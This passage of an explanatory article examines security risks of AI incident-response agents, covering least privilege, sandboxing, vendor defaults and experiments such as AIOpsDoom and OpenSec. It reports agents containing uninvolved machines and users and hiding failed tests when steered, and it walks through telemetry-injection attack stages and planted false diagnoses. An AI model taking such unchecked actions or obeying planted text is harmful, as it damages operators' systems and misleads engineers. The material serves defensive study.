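# Risks that access control and sandboxing leave open in AI-driven incident response

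## How AI agents handle incidents and which controls protect them

An incident response agent is a language-model system that investigates an outage or intrusion in a computer system and proposes or carries out a response. The model uses tools, which are functions for searching records, querying a cloud provider or running a command. Engineers call the IT side of this work AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe the goal of AIOps as less downtime and lower operating costs than human-driven methods achieve. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft sell incident response agents to their cloud customers.

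An agent that can repair a system can also damage it, so operators limit its permissions, run its code in isolation, screen the text it reads and sometimes require a person's consent before it acts. These controls prevent a good deal of harm, but they do not ensure that a permitted action is the right one or that the evidence behind it is true. Residual risk is the harm that remains possible even when every stated control works as designed, and with these agents much of it comes from those two gaps.

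### An online shop with 20 services

A hypothetical online shop runs its website on 20 separate programs, called services, which do jobs such as listing products, storing baskets, taking payments and checking passwords. Each service runs as several identical copies on rented computers, and the shop's engineers put out a new version, or release, of it every week or two. An incident is an event that interrupts or threatens these services, such as checkout no longer accepting orders or a stranger getting into a staff account.

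Nobody can watch 20 programs directly, so the programs record their own behaviour. These records are called telemetry, and Pasquini and colleagues sort them into logs, metrics and traces.

- Logs are text records of single events, such as an error or a change of status. A failed card payment adds a line to the payment service's log.
- Metrics are measurements over time, such as processor load, requests per second or errors per minute.
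- Traces follow one request from service to service. A trace can show that a slow purchase spent 40 milliseconds in the basket service and nine seconds waiting for the payment service.

Observability tools collect this data, store it in searchable form and raise an alert when a measurement exceeds a set limit, for instance when too many visitors request missing pages within a few minutes.

The shop's agent may read all the telemetry and carry out remediations, which are actions meant to end an incident. It may restart any service, scale it (run more or fewer copies) or roll it back (replace the current release with an earlier one). The shop keeps five earlier releases of each service, so the agent has 100 possible rollbacks. It cannot edit code, delete data or change anyone's access.

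### From alarm to remediation

Products differ in their details, but Pasquini and colleagues reduce the agent's working cycle to activation, analysis and the submission of a solution.

An AI agent usually starts work when it receives an alert, which may come from a fixed rule, a program that spots unusual patterns, a support ticket or an engineer's chat message. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how this happens in one product, AWS DevOps Agent. An alarm on a metric sends a notification, which starts a small program. The program signs the alarm data with a secret key and posts it to the agent, and no person takes part. The signature lets the agent check that the alarm came from a sender who holds the key, but it doesn't show what made the metric rise.

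During analysis, the agent queries the telemetry over several rounds, using each answer to choose the next query. In the AWS firewall scenarios, it reads firewall logs, network traffic records, routing tables and recent configuration changes to find the change that cut the connection. Once the agent decides on a cause, it submits a diagnosis and a repair.

Suppose the shop's checkout slows down at 14:10. The alert starts the agent, which finds that memory use has climbed since 13:55, that the log shows repeated out-of-memory errors, and that a new release of the checkout service went live at 13:54. It concludes that the new release is wasting memory and chooses to roll back to the previous one. If there had been no new release and the traffic metric had shown a surge in customers, the same slowdown would have been a reason to run more copies of the service.

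Microsoft presents this flexibility as the advantage over older automation scripts, which run the same action whatever the context. It also creates a security risk, because if an agent chooses its action based on the evidence, anyone who can shape that evidence has some influence over the action.

The last step depends on the mode. In advisory mode, which Pasquini and colleagues call human-in-the-loop, the agent recommends a repair and an engineer carries it out. In autonomous mode, the agent handles the incident from end to end. The two modes can overlap, because another program can act on an advisory agent's recommendations. In a design published by AWS, the DevOps Agent's plan goes to a coding agent, which writes the fix and submits it for review. The only human step is approving that code change. The investigating agent changes nothing itself, but its diagnosis determines what the coding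 agent tries to fix.

### The same cycle in a security operations centre

Incident response deals with both outages and intrusions. Larger organisations handle intrusions in a security operations centre, a unit that watches their systems for attackers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the centre's work into detection, analysis and response.

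During detection, firewalls, operating systems and network monitors generate alerts about suspicious activity. Analysis starts with triage, in which junior analysts (tier 1) decide whether each alert is real and how urgent it is, and pass the serious ones to tier 2 for investigation and repair. Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders who haven't triggered an alert, and tier 4 manages the centre. Response means containing the threat, removing the attacker and restoring the affected systems. Typical remediations are blocking a network address or disconnecting a machine.

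Automating this work is attractive because analysts face more alerts than they can read, most tier 1 work is monotonous, and, according to industry estimates cited in the survey, 1.8 to 4 million security jobs are unfilled worldwide. Large companies have already started automating it. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I. Agents* (2026) that Amazon uses AI to detect and respond to threats across its own systems far faster than people could.

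An agent doing triage can cause harm with only read permission. If the shop's agent attributes a burst of failed logins to a forgetful customer when someone was in fact guessing passwords, the alert closes and the attacker carries on. Security incidents also differ from ordinary outages because an attacker may be present while the agent works and has good reason to mislead it.

### Text that outsiders write

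Such an opponent does not need to break into the telemetry store. A web service logs part of what its visitors send, and it does so for good reason: an engineer who wants to reproduce an error needs to know what request caused it. A line in the shop's log might look like this:

`14:02:11 ERROR catalogue "unknown product" path=/product/2421 client="Mozilla/5.0"`

The shop's software supplied the time, the severity, the name of the service and the description of the error. The visitor supplied the path, which is the part of the web address they asked for, and the client field, or browser string, which is the text a browser uses to identify itself. Anyone who writes their own program can put other text in the client field. If the service logs usernames from failed logins, it records whatever the visitor typed. Another common field holds the address of the page the visitor came from. Pasquini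 and colleagues use that field in their illustration, where a request for a non-existent product carries the attacker's text into the error log. A visitor can send text in any of these fields without an account or password.

Metrics hold numbers, so they leave less room for text, but visitors can affect those numbers. A hundred requests for a missing page raise the error count and can trigger the alert that starts the agent. An outsider can therefore affect the first step of the cycle as well as the second.

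Security engineers have long known about log injection, in which an attacker forges or cuts off log entries, often to hide their tracks. Older forms typically abuse the log's format, for example by inserting a character that starts a new line. Pasquini and colleagues use the term telemetry injection for the version aimed at agents, in which ordinary requests cause a system to record text of the attacker's choosing in a field that a language model will later read. Because the format stays intact, defences that enforce a strict log format do not help.

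That makes telemetry injection a route for prompt injection, an attack in which someone who controls part of a model's input tries to replace the model's task with another. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model, for example in its chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places hostile text in data that the model reads later, such as a web page, a document or a log. The indirect form matters most here because few strangers can chat with a company's incident response agent. AWS lists logs and resource tags (labels that staff attach to servers and databases) among the data its agent routinely reads.

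The hostile text can be a command, or it can give a false but plausible explanation of an error and suggest a repair that benefits the attacker. Either way, the attacker uses authority that the agent holds legitimately, which computer scientists call the confused deputy problem.

### Four controls and the question each one answers

Operators rely on four standard controls, and each answers a different question about the agent.

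| Control | Question | Setting in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: giving a program only the permissions its task requires | What may the agent read or change at all? | Read telemetry; restart, scale or roll back the 20 services |
| Sandbox: an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach | What can code reach while the agent runs it? | The telemetry store, the release system and a short list of approved outside addresses |
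| Input filter: a classifier or rule set that tries to detect hostile text before the model reads it | Does this text look like an attack? | A classifier scans log lines before the model reads them |
| Human approval: a person's consent before an action takes effect | Does someone responsible agree to this action now? | On in advisory mode, off in autonomous mode |

Least privilege is the oldest of these controls. People usually judge an agent's permissions against those of the employee it works for. Observer reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent should at most inherit that employee's permissions, and that he expects many jobs to call for less. The shop's agent meets this standard, since an on-call engineer could do everything on its list and much more.

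Permissions and sandboxes both restrict what an agent can reach, so people often confuse them. If an agent writes a short script to count errors in a log file, the sandbox prevents a faulty or malicious script from reading other files on the machine or connecting to an unlisted address. Permissions govern the requests that the agent makes to other systems, such as asking the release system for a rollback. If a rollback request leaves by an approved route, the sandbox lets it through like any other allowed traffic.

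An input filter screens text before it reaches the agent, and it can judge only how that text looks. Some attacks are recognizable this way, but a log line that falsely blames an outage on a faulty database version looks the same as a true one.

Of the four controls, only approval lets a person question whether the agent's chosen repair makes sense. Its value depends on what that person sees. An engineer who gets a one-line summary at night, drawn from the same telemetry the agent read, has little basis for disputing the agent's choice.

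### What two products permit by default

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's incident response agent for its Azure cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running. The agent's permissions determine which resources it can reach, and a separate setting, the run mode, determines whether it needs approval before acting. In Review mode, it proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards.

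Microsoft's default for new incident response plans is less cautious than its own advice. A new agent starts in Review mode, but that setting is only a fallback. Customers configure how alerts are handled in incident response plans, and each plan has its own mode, which starts as Autonomous according to Microsoft's documentation of June 2026. Microsoft recommends Autonomous for incidents on test systems, but Review for production incidents and security alerts. It also suggests two to four weeks of observation before a customer switches any trigger to Autonomous.

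The Approve button also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds checks, the agent can send an email, post to a Teams channel or query an outside data source based on its own reasoning and the plan's instructions.

An agent can make repairs unattended only if its incident plan is set to Autonomous and its account can make changes. Microsoft explains that an agent with a read-only account must ask an administrator to lend it authority for the operation, even in Autonomous mode.

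The product's approval rules were originally stricter. Microsoft's July 2025 preview documentation required approval for any action the agent took on a user's behalf. In October 2025, Microsoft still promised that by default the agent would never write to Azure resources without explicit human approval.

AWS started with stricter limits but has also moved towards letting its agent act. Its DevOps Agent became AWS Ops Agent in December 2026. AWS presented the new version as the next evolution of the old, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). As late as June 2026, the agent's tools could open tickets and support cases but change nothing else, and AWS listed this limit among its safeguards against prompt injection. In July, AWS tightened the isolation of the agent's sandboxes. Each now runs in its own small virtual machine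 for a single investigation, and cloud commands from inside it are read-only.

On 25 August, AWS introduced directed actions, which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. According to AWS's *What's new*, read operations are on by default, and operations that create or modify resources are off. To let the agent make changes, a customer must register a role for it (a set of permissions that the agent can take on) and then switch the feature on.

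An engineer tried this within days and found that the ready-made role allowed nearly everything in the account except managing identities and credentials (Takayama, 2026, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*). AWS describes the role as an upper limit and adds narrower limits within it. Each change needs an operator's approval. The agent then receives temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation on the approved resources, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. The agent also refuses some operations even with approval, including deleting resources and altering the boundaries on its own permissions.

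Takayama staged two faults to test the arrangement. In the first, he removed a firewall rule so that an application lost its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan, but AWS's short list did not include the operation that would have restored the rule, so the agent could not carry out a harmless and correct repair. In the second, a missing network route had cut a connection. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route and brought the application back. The test did not include a plan based on false evidence, which the operator would have had to judge correctly. AWS's *Document history* lists a further addition on 2 December 2026 of mitigation plans that an operator runs one stage at a time and can stop or roll back.

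AWS says the models behind the agent come with classifiers that detect prompt injection. Its mid-2026 security guidance also makes customers responsible for connecting only data sources whose contents they trust, and for limiting who can use the systems that produce logs, tickets and other inputs. A company can meet these requirements for an internal payroll system with a few hundred known users, but not for the online shop, because anyone with a browser can add a line to the shop's logs, and the agent needs those lines to find out why checkout is failing.

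## Why least privilege leaves harmful actions open

Suppose the shop has set its controls as intended and runs the agent in autonomous mode. A visitor plants a false explanation in the log, and the agent responds by rolling the password service back to a release with a known security hole. The controls were correctly configured but didn't stop the rollback, because the agent had permission for it, the request left the sandbox by an approved route, and the input filter passed the planted text as an ordinary log line.

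### Residual risk and faulty controls

A harm is residual only if it can happen while every control the operator has chosen is present, correctly set and working as designed. Adding a control can therefore change whether a harm is residual. The rollback above is residual under the shop's current controls. If the shop added a rule against releases with known security holes, the same rollback could happen only if that rule failed, so the harm would come from a faulty control and would no longer be residual.

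Many AI agent failures have known fixes that leave the agent's job unchanged, so they are not among the risks that access control and sandboxing leave open. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four such failures that the company's security testers kept finding over six months: agents without access control, tools that could run any code, no limits on outgoing network traffic, and passwords or keys in plain text. Another is the miscommunication that, according to ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, accidentally gave Anthropic's models internet access during testing.

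Residual risk is harder to remove because it comes from the capabilities that make the agent useful. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* makes this argument about agents that read private data, take in outside text and act on it, and says their exposure "isn't a misconfiguration". NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* covers standard controls, including network limits, file access and isolation, but treats inaccurate or manipulated output as the user's responsibility. A company could follow all of that advice and still have an agent act on a false diagnosis.

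### From a permission to a harmful repair

The case that least privilege cannot close this gap rests on three premises.

1. A permission specifies an actor, an action and an object. For example, the agent may roll back the checkout service.
2. Whether a remediation is right depends on the true state of the system at that moment.
3. The agent learns about that state from evidence that an attacker can influence.

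If all three are true, some permitted actions will be harmful, and an attacker can sometimes induce the agent to take them.

Rules in real permission systems can depend on more than the actor, the action and the object. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend a policy engine, a separate program that evaluates each tool call by what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. The shop could use one to allow rollbacks only in the hour after a new release. This would prevent pointless rollbacks when nothing had changed recently, and a visitor cannot forge the time of a release. But the rule could not determine whether the release caused the slowdown, since a surge of customers might have begun in the same hour. A rule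 that could determine the cause would have to do the diagnosis itself, which would make the agent unnecessary.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's authority as a set of tools for reading, a set of tools for making changes, and a set of gates that no action can bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rollback rules. Least privilege shrinks the two sets of tools, but only a gate can check whether a particular use of a tool makes sense, and it needs reliable information to do so.

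Some actions can be judged without knowing the true state of the system. Deleting all the backups is almost always wrong, so least privilege withholds the permission. Reading a metric never changes anything. But whether a restart, scaling change or rollback helps or harms depends on the state. Rolling back checkout at 14:10 ends the outage if the new release is wasting memory. If the cause is a surge in customers, the same rollback removes a good release and leaves the shop with too few copies of the service. The actor, the action and the object are identical in both cases.

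*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". Pasquini and colleagues measured how easily an outsider can do this. Their tool, which had no special privileges, sent 120 requests to a test social network and left its text in 29 telemetry records.

However, an outsider can only add records, and cannot change old entries, the code that writes new ones or the shop's release history. An agent that checked every diagnosis against these sources would be much harder to mislead, so the argument also depends on whether agents do this.

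### Four models with only the proper tools

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this in a simulated intrusion. The attacker begins with a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to take data out. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, and it can contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. A sensible permission policy would allow all of these actions because they are ordinary tools for the job. Some of the evidence contains text planted to steer the agent towards a wrong target.

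Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. For planted text written to fit the incident, the last column of the table gives the share of cases in which the agent used a name or address that appeared only in that text.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containments preceded by trusted evidence on the target | Steered by fitting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
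| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 15% |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against uninvolved machines, domains or users as well. Three of the four made most of their containments without first checking trusted evidence about the target. Text that resembled part of the incident was considerably more dangerous than crude commands to ignore instructions, which steered the agents in at most 7% of cases.

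Wrong actions were also far more common than measured cases of steering. Much of the harm may therefore have come from the agent acting too hastily, although text can influence a decision without leaving a name as evidence. These unprompted mistakes are part of the residual risk because the agent had permission to take those actions too.

The exact rates should be treated with caution. Barnes simulated one common intrusion pattern and did not test human analysts for comparison. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The paper also gives the number of standard test scenarios as 20 in one place and 40 in another. The models date from around the start of 2026, so newer ones may show more restraint. The results still support the argument that least privilege leaves harmful actions open, because agents with only appropriate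 tools frequently used them on the wrong target, and an attacker's text could sometimes determine the target.

### Hardy's compiler

The idea that a program can misuse authority it properly holds is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so the operators allowed it to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

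A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer learned the billing file's name and entered it. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. It couldn't refuse names in its own directory either, because someone with rights there might make a legitimate request. Banning the billing file's name would have protected only one of several sensitive files. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe when the operators added the permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the operators but had no way to indicate which it was using.

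His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

The shop's agent resembles the compiler because it has authority over the services, the visitor has none, and the release system checks only the agent's permissions. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* applies Hardy's term "confused deputy" to operations agents because attackers can influence the tickets, chat messages and logs that these agents use to make decisions.

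But the agent's vulnerability is harder to fix. Hardy's customer supplied a file name through an input meant for file names, and a programmer could find the line of code that used it. The model receives the visitor's text in the same stream as the alert and the genuine records, and no line of code separates the visitor's influence from everyone else's.

Capabilities also help less here than in the compiler's case. The attack would still work if the shop issued its agent a capability for every permitted action and gave visitors none, because the visitor supplies a false reason to use authority the agent already holds for this purpose, not an object to act on. The agent's job includes rolling back the password service, whereas the compiler was never supposed to write debugging output to the billing file.

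In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from confused deputy attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity. Strict integrity means that untrusted input has no influence on trusted results. An agent that diagnoses faults from logs containing visitors' input cannot fully meet that standard.

### Counting the shop's permitted actions

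The shop's agent can choose from 20 restarts, 20 scalings and 100 rollbacks, for a total of 140 permitted actions. If exactly one would end the incident, the agent's permissions still allow 139 wrong ones.

Many of those 139 would do little damage. An unnecessary restart of the product catalogue might cause a few seconds of disruption. The number of wrong actions varies, since two repairs may both work, and all 140 actions are wrong if the fault is in the card company's own systems. The count also includes scaling only once per service, although running two copies and running 50 have very different effects. It shows how much the permissions leave to the agent's judgement, but it is a poor guide to how likely harm is.

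A stricter operator could limit each investigation to the service that raised the alert. The agent would then have 7 possible actions: one restart, one scaling and five rollbacks. If one is right, 6 are wrong, which is 96% fewer wrong actions than without this limit.

An attacker needs only one harmful action and may be able to influence which service raises an alert. A few hundred failed logins could trigger an alert on the password service, as could a few hundred requests for missing products on the catalogue. Pasquini and colleagues note that attackers can choose which errors to cause so that they match the false explanation they have planted.

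Suppose the engineers fixed a security hole in the password service in the release before the current one. Of the five earlier releases, only the latest contains the fix, so returning to any of the other four would reopen the hole. Four of the seven remaining actions would therefore help an attacker who knows about it. Pasquini and colleagues built an attack tool, AIOpsDoom, to prompt this kind of repair.

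A narrow scope can keep an agent from fixing an incident even when nobody is attacking. If the basket service runs out of memory, customers may first notice that checkout is slow, and the alert may come from checkout. An agent confined to checkout then has seven actions available, but all of them are wrong because the fault is in the basket service. Takayama ran into a similar limit when AWS's list of permitted operations left out the one that would have restored his firewall rule.

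### Permissions that expire or follow the incident

Supporters of strict permissions can fairly reply that they never claimed permissions would give an agent good judgement. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson call default-deny the most critical pattern in agent security. Default-deny blocks every tool call that the operator has not expressly allowed. It works even while the model is misbehaving, so the shop's agent can't delete the customer database, however convincing a planted log line is.

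Rittenhouse and Johnson also want an agent to see only what the user it serves can see. This rule suits an assistant that answers one employee's questions, but an alarm starts the shop's agent, so it has no such user. The nearest substitute is the on-call engineer, who can do far more than the agent's 140 actions.

Temporary permissions reduce the time during which an agent can do harm. If the shop has 10 hours of incidents in a 720-hour month and the agent can make changes only during incidents, it has that access 1.4% of the time. Between incidents, neither a faulty agent nor a thief who steals its credentials can make changes.

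Temporary permissions help much less against telemetry injection, because the attacker can trigger the alert that grants them. Keeping them short doesn't help much either when an agent acts within seconds, since even 10 minutes is long enough for a bad rollback. It also matters whether a permission covers one use or many. NVIDIA wants fresh approval each time an action would break a sandbox's limits, rather than one approval that covers repeated runs.

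Per-incident scoping reduces the number of objects the agent can reach, as in the cut from 140 actions to seven. It works only if the system's actual boundaries match the ones on paper. Simon Willison describes an agent with the narrow job of sorting bug reports for the coding tool Cline. It shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the program that published new releases. An attacker who deceived the sorting agent could plant something in the cache and steal the publishing secrets. The operators could have prevented this by separating the caches, so it was a fault in the scoping. The shop would need to look for similar links, such as a settings file that the password service shares with checkout.

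### Argument checks with a deceived model

A tool call consists of an action and its arguments, such as the address for an email or the release for a rollback. An argument check compares the arguments with a rule before the action runs. It can still block a harmful call when an attack has manipulated the model.

In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) gave six small open models the same 15 office tasks in a system with no route to the internet. He hid instructions in quarterly reports that the models had to read. Each model acted on them in zero to six of 12 attempts. The email tool accepted only company addresses, and no message left the company. No model deleted a record.

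The check also stopped models that tried to send mail or data outside. IBM's Granite-4.0-1B, one of the most easily deceived, normally wrote no outside addresses because the server running it limited its output to what the address rule allowed. When Mikhalev hid the rule from this model, it tried to send mail outside 37 times, and the email tool blocked every attempt. Another model ignored all the hidden instructions but tried 18 times to send data outside because its users had asked it to, and the tool blocked those attempts too.

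The check let through 47 emails that four of the six models sent to colleagues inside the company without anyone requesting them. Granite-4.0-1B sent 17 of these. The rule could separate inside addresses from outside ones, but it had no information about which colleagues should receive a message.

Similarly, the shop could check each rollback's target against the engineers' own list of vulnerable releases, which visitors can't edit. In the password example, this simple rule eliminates four rollbacks, which is a large gain. Three actions remain, and if one of them is right, the other two are wrong. The check still doesn't show whether a restart is needed.

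Checks on individual calls can also miss harm caused by a combination of calls. The agent might reduce the checkout service to one running copy, which is reasonable at night, and then restart that copy, which is reasonable after a memory error. Together, the two steps take checkout offline. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that the security researcher Elad Meged found the same pattern in coding agents. A system approved a command because it looked safe and then published the output by default, and Meged said neither decision was wrong alone.

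### An agent that summarises failed tests

*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a later experiment that is closer to incident response, using an agent that reads failed software tests and posts a summary for the engineers. Cypress checks whether a web page behaves as intended. When a test fails, the error message shows the expected text and the text found on the page, so it can include anything a customer typed there.

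In the test, one such message contained a 407-character delivery note. The note began as a normal delivery instruction, but the rest was addressed to the AI assistant. That part described the failure as a known false alarm and contained requests to leave it out of the summary, send the details to an outside address, and call a tool that runs system commands.

Mikhalev ran the set-up 55 times in November 2026 with three open models. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, and the other two did so in 12 and 9 triages. The agent had no passwords or keys for the test system, the chat service or the cluster of machines, and it could post only once, through a separate program. Mikhalev reports that these controls stopped every attempt.

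The method supports the limited conclusion that containment doesn't have to depend on a model that resists deception, since tight controls contained a model that followed the attacker 95% of the time. It provides much weaker evidence of how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. Mikhalev designed both the scenario and its defences, and the 55 runs repeated one note on a small test page, whereas an attacker who knew the controls would have written a different note.

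The experiment also points to a harm that network limits don't address. Only two of the five kinds of damage that Mikhalev lists need the network. An agent can hide a failed test by leaving it out of the summary, and engineers who rely on that summary may then publish a faulty release. Posting summaries is the agent's job, so the agent would have no purpose without that permission.

### Harm from a read-only agent

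Removing all write access cuts the shop's permitted changes from 140 to zero, so the agent can no longer take down a service or reopen a security hole by itself. Help Net Security calls read-only assistance "useful and low-risk". Bilal and colleagues found that the evidence for it is comparatively strong, but that the evidence is less complete for agents that come closer to making changes. A read-only agent also satisfies what SC Media calls the Rule of Two, under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself.

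An agent may be unsafe when its logs are false, even if there is strong evidence that it is helpful when they are accurate. A read-only agent still produces a report that may lead someone to act or decide not to.

An agent's report can do harm by leading an engineer to the wrong cause. Pasquini and colleagues observed that agents sometimes added true details, such as the exact version of the web server, to the attacker's false explanation. An engineer who recognises the version number has more reason to trust the rest of the explanation. The engineer then carries out a rollback with much wider permissions than the agent has.

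A report can also do harm by wrongly closing a case, as with the failed logins blamed on a forgetful customer. Even a model that can only classify can make this mistake. In Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), misleading comments cut one model's detection of malicious scripts from 90% to 67%.

Some of this risk exists without an agent, because engineers also read logs and a false entry can mislead them. An engineer is more likely than an agent to ignore a strange instruction inside an error message, but may not notice it if the agent has turned it into a tidy diagnosis. Calling read-only agents low-risk is therefore reasonable when engineers treat the reports as an extra opinion, keep the original alerts open, and check the proposed cause against records that outsiders can't write to. The claim is much weaker when engineers rely on the report instead of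 doing that work.

Least privilege is weakest when another program acts on a read-only agent's report. In the AWS design with a coding agent, a false diagnosis can become a code change after a single human approval. To know what a read-only agent can cause, an operator has to count the permissions of every person and program that acts on its reports.

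## Harmful repairs prompted by false telemetry

An outsider can turn an incident response agent against its operator by misleading it about the cause of an incident. The agent still pursues its operator's goal of ending the incident and chooses a repair that its permissions allow, but its belief about the cause is false. An attack of this kind led to the rollback that reopened a security hole in the shop's password service.

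Most of the direct evidence comes from a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Pasquini and colleagues. Their tool, AIOpsDoom, runs the attack from outside the target and works without information about the target's inner workings, the agent's model or whether a person reviews the repairs.

### False diagnoses, forged logs and hostile orders

In telemetry injection, an attacker enters a false explanation for a system failure into a field that the service logs, such as a username. The service records the text accurately, so an auditor who checked the log for tampering would find none. Classic log forging differs in that it makes the log describe an event that never happened.

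*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks by what the model mistakes the hostile text for. In instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the text were part of its operator's instructions, so it drops its task and takes up the attacker's. In agent data injection, it treats the text as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender, so it continues with its own task but relies on information supplied by the attacker. The difference matters because most defences try to separate instructions from data. Against the strongest defences tested in the paper, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and data injection in up to 50%.

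AIOpsDoom is closer to data injection, although the attacker doesn't need to disguise the text as a trusted field. The attacker can put it in a username or web address, and the agent may still treat it as true.

Log forging is also harder to prevent when a language model reads the logs. The usual protection is escaping, which marks special characters so that a program treats them as plain text. Ordinary programs follow those marks exactly, but Choi and colleagues found that models sometimes read escaped or slightly wrong characters as the start of a new record. Attacks exploiting this succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts on JSON, a common data format, across the six models they tested.

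An attacker may be able to cause a false diagnosis without injecting any text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who falsifies counts of successes and failures until a coding agent recommends a malicious software library. An outsider could try something similar at the shop by sending several hundred broken requests just after a new release. The agent would see errors climb within minutes of the release, just as they would after a faulty one, and an input filter would have no hostile text to detect.

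Automated defenders had this weakness before they used language models. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) studied an attacker who falsifies the apparent state of machines to make a trained defender less likely to choose its best action. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) considered an attacker who produces misleading observations by acting on the network rather than editing the readings directly. Pasquini and colleagues, whose own attacker needs only the public website, point out that the attacker in the 2021 work had already broken into the network.

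### The stages of an attack

AIOpsDoom first scans the target to identify which programs face the internet and, where possible, their versions. A crawler then records the requests that a browser sends while someone uses the site, to list the places that accept input. The attacker also chooses the repair that the agent should make, such as reverting to a version with a known security hole.

Next, the tool sends requests that are likely to fail, because applications usually log the input that caused an error. It puts the planted text into one input field after another and requests pages that don't exist. It sends many of these requests because it can't detect which ones reach the telemetry.

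For the attack to work, the agent must then start an investigation and read what the attacker has planted. If alerts activate the agent, the failed requests can often trigger one as well. If it responds to tickets, the attacker may be able to report a plausible fault. If it inspects the system on a schedule, the attacker leaves signs of trouble and waits for the next inspection.

In the exploitation stage, the agent or an engineer carries out the repair, and the attacker uses the weakness it creates.

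Pasquini and colleagues traced one attack on a test social network. The errors set off an availability alert, and the agent first checked network errors, dropped packets and memory use. At its fifth step it opened the web server's log, which contained the planted text. It concluded that an outdated web server was causing the errors and recommended an upgrade from a software source that the attacker had named. The agent accepted this repair advice even though there was no legitimate reason for it to appear in the log.

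### A plausible cause and a matching fix

The lead of the planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors the agent is investigating, and the body recommends a fix that would make sense if that cause were real. For the shop's password service, the lead might attribute failed logins to an incompatibility in the current release, and the body might recommend going back to an earlier one.

The attacker chooses the explanation and the errors together because both have to fit the alert. Details from reconnaissance, such as the web server's name and version, make the explanation more specific.

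Pasquini and colleagues call this technique adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds an easy way to satisfy the measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. An incident response agent succeeds by submitting a cause and a repair, and the attacker supplies both ready-made.

Writing such text takes little skill. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the results of a scan, the alert they expected to trigger and the repair they wanted, and the model produced a list of suitable explanations.

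To test whether the framing mattered, they also attached the harmful repair to ten standard prompt injection phrases from public sources, such as ones telling the model to ignore its instructions or play a character without rules. They used the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, switched off the model provider's external safeguards, and ran each phrase three times. None succeeded. The agent recognised an attack in 53.6% of runs, ignored the text in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the rest. The false diagnoses had succeeded in all 15 trials with that combination, according to the results table in the paper's extended version.

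This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of a false diagnosis. Developers train models to resist well-known injection phrases, and the researchers tailored the diagnoses to each application but did not tailor the ten phrases. A tailored order might have worked at least some of the time. Still, the test shows that an agent can recognise a crude attack and yet accept the same repair when it comes with a plausible reason.

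### Results of the 180 trials

The main experiment used three test applications from AIOpsLab, a standard test suite for operations agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. On each application, it tested two agent frameworks, the programs that organise a model's steps and tool calls. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, while Flash adds workflow supervision and lessons from past failures. Each framework ran with GPT-4o and with GPT-4.1.

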